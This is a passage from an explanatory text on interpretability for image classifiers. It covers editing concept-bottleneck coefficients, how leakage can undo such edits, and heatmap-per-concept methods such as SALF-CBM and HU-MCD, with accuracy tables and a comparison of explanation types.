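Coefficients make a fault easier to fix once someone has found it. A heatmap may show that a classifier recognises wolves by the snow around them, but the developer cannot correct the classifier by editing the heatmap and has to collect new photographs or retrain. With a linear head over patterns, the developer can set the coefficient of snow to zero, which changes the decision rule for every photograph.

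Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou tested such edits in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022). In their user study, people's edits made classifiers more accurate in a new setting, without retraining or any data from that setting.

Leakage can undo an edit of this kind. Suppose an invented classifier computes

$$\ell_{\text{wolf}} = -1.5 + 2.0\,s_{\text{snow}} + 3.0\,s_{\text{fur}}$$

where a positive logit means "wolf" and a negative one "husky". The fur score should depend only on the animal, but it has learned to respond to snow as well. The same husky scores 0.9 for thick fur on snow and 0.4 on grass.

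| Husky | Original logit | Logit with the snow coefficient at zero |
|---|---|---|
| On snow | +3.2 | +1.2 |
| On grass | −0.3 | −0.3 |

The edited classifier still classifies the husky on snow as a wolf, even though snow no longer appears in the explanation. An auditor who reads the new coefficients would wrongly conclude that the problem is solved.

An edit can also fail when no score leaks. A softmax head's predictions depend only on differences between class scores, so setting the snow coefficient to zero for "wolf" achieves little if "husky" keeps a coefficient of −2. If the pattern is a suppressor, removing it makes the classifier more sensitive to the disturbance that the pattern was cancelling. The best check is to photograph the same animals against different backgrounds, or paste them onto different backgrounds, and see whether the predictions still change.

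### A heatmap for each pattern

Each row of the tiger table is a small heatmap for one pattern. Displaying the rows shows both what the evidence is and where it is in the image, and two recent methods do this.

*Show and Tell* (Benou and Riklin Raviv, 2025) introduces SALF-CBM, a concept bottleneck that preserves positions. It takes its concepts from a language model, as label-free CBM does. It locates them in every training image with red circles and CLIP, as language-anchored decomposition does, placing the circles on a 7 by 7 grid. A new layer on the frozen backbone learns to reproduce CLIP's similarities, which gives one map per concept. The method then averages each map and fits a sparse head to the averages with GLM-SAGA. At 49 circles per image, ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million training images require more than 60 million CLIP encodings, but these are computed only once.

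| Model | Birds | Scenes | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 76.7% | 48.6% | 76.1% |
| Original activations, sparse head | 76.0% | 38.5% | 74.4% |
| Label-free CBM, sparse head | 74.3% | 43.7% | 72.0% |
| SALF-CBM, sparse head | 74.4% | 46.7% | 75.3% |
| SALF-CBM, dense head | 76.2% | 49.4% | 76.3% |

On ImageNet, SALF-CBM loses less than a percentage point of accuracy with a sparse head, but its explanations are not always short. For a photograph labelled "toy store", the three largest contributions add up to 7.5 and all the others to 3.9. For one labelled "crate", the top three (a wooden board, pallets and cargo) add up to only 3.3, and the others to 6.2. Three heatmaps would then cover about a third of the total contribution.

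Benou and Riklin Raviv also compared their heatmaps with outlines of the main object in 4,276 ImageNet photographs. SALF-CBM marked 76.9% of pixels correctly, compared with 73.0% for the best of six other methods and 71.3% for Grad-CAM. But they used a special version whose concepts were the class names, so the result is weak evidence of how accurate the maps for parts and materials are. Close agreement with the object's outline also does not prove that a heatmap is faithful, because if a classifier recognises wolves by snow, a faithful heatmap should highlight the snow instead of the wolf.

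Twenty-five people rated how well SALF-CBM's concept names fitted the images with the highest scores. The average rating was 3.6 out of 5, compared with 2.9 for names automatically given to an ordinary network's activations. The concept labels still come from CLIP, so any systematic labelling errors CLIP makes could carry over to SALF-CBM.

Because the maps are part of the classifier, a user can change a concept's score in one region of a photograph. In one example, the model mistook a traffic light for a parking meter, and its maps showed that it had detected street signs where the lights were. Raising the scores for "a flashing light" and "the ability to change color" in that region corrected the prediction. This shows that local edits can change the prediction, but whoever chose those concepts already knew the right answer. The ability to change color also isn't visible in a still photograph,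 so its score must measure something else.

HU-MCD leaves the original network unchanged. It uses the Segment Anything Model, a general-purpose segmentation network, to divide 400 images of a class into objects and parts. It passes each segment through the classifier with a masking technique that limits the effect of removing the surroundings, then clusters the segments by their activations. Each cluster defines a pattern with several directions in activation space. Another component captures what the patterns leave out, so the contributions add up exactly to the network's logit.

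The heatmaps follow the edges of segments, which makes them easier to read than an enlarged grid. For "tailed frog", one of the patterns was human hands, a background feature that a developer would want to know about. Grobrügge and colleagues report that their method did better than ACE or MCD on deletion and insertion tests. They tested only ten classes, and the contributions are exact only for a layer followed entirely by linear operations. As with other patterns made up of several directions, no single coefficient describes a pattern's effect in every photograph.

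The table compares the three kinds of explanation. Accuracy costs are relative to the original network.

| | Heatmap | Coefficients and contributions | Heatmap for each pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answered | Where is the evidence in this photograph? | Which patterns count for or against the class, and how much? | Which patterns count, and where are they? |
| Access needed | Outputs only for occlusion; internal values for most others | Activations, and the old head or permission to replace it | Feature maps or segments, and the old or a new head |
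| Data needed | The photograph | Images for finding or labelling patterns; class labels for a new head | The same, plus local concept scores or segments |
| Accuracy cost | None | None for a rewritten head; often several points for a short new one | None for HU-MCD; 0.8 to 2.4 points for sparse SALF-CBM |
| Known failures | Some methods ignore the weights; opposing evidence can cancel; little help in spotting errors | Correlated patterns, leakage and wrong labels; no positions | Inherits the faults of its patterns; a few maps may omit most of the evidence |
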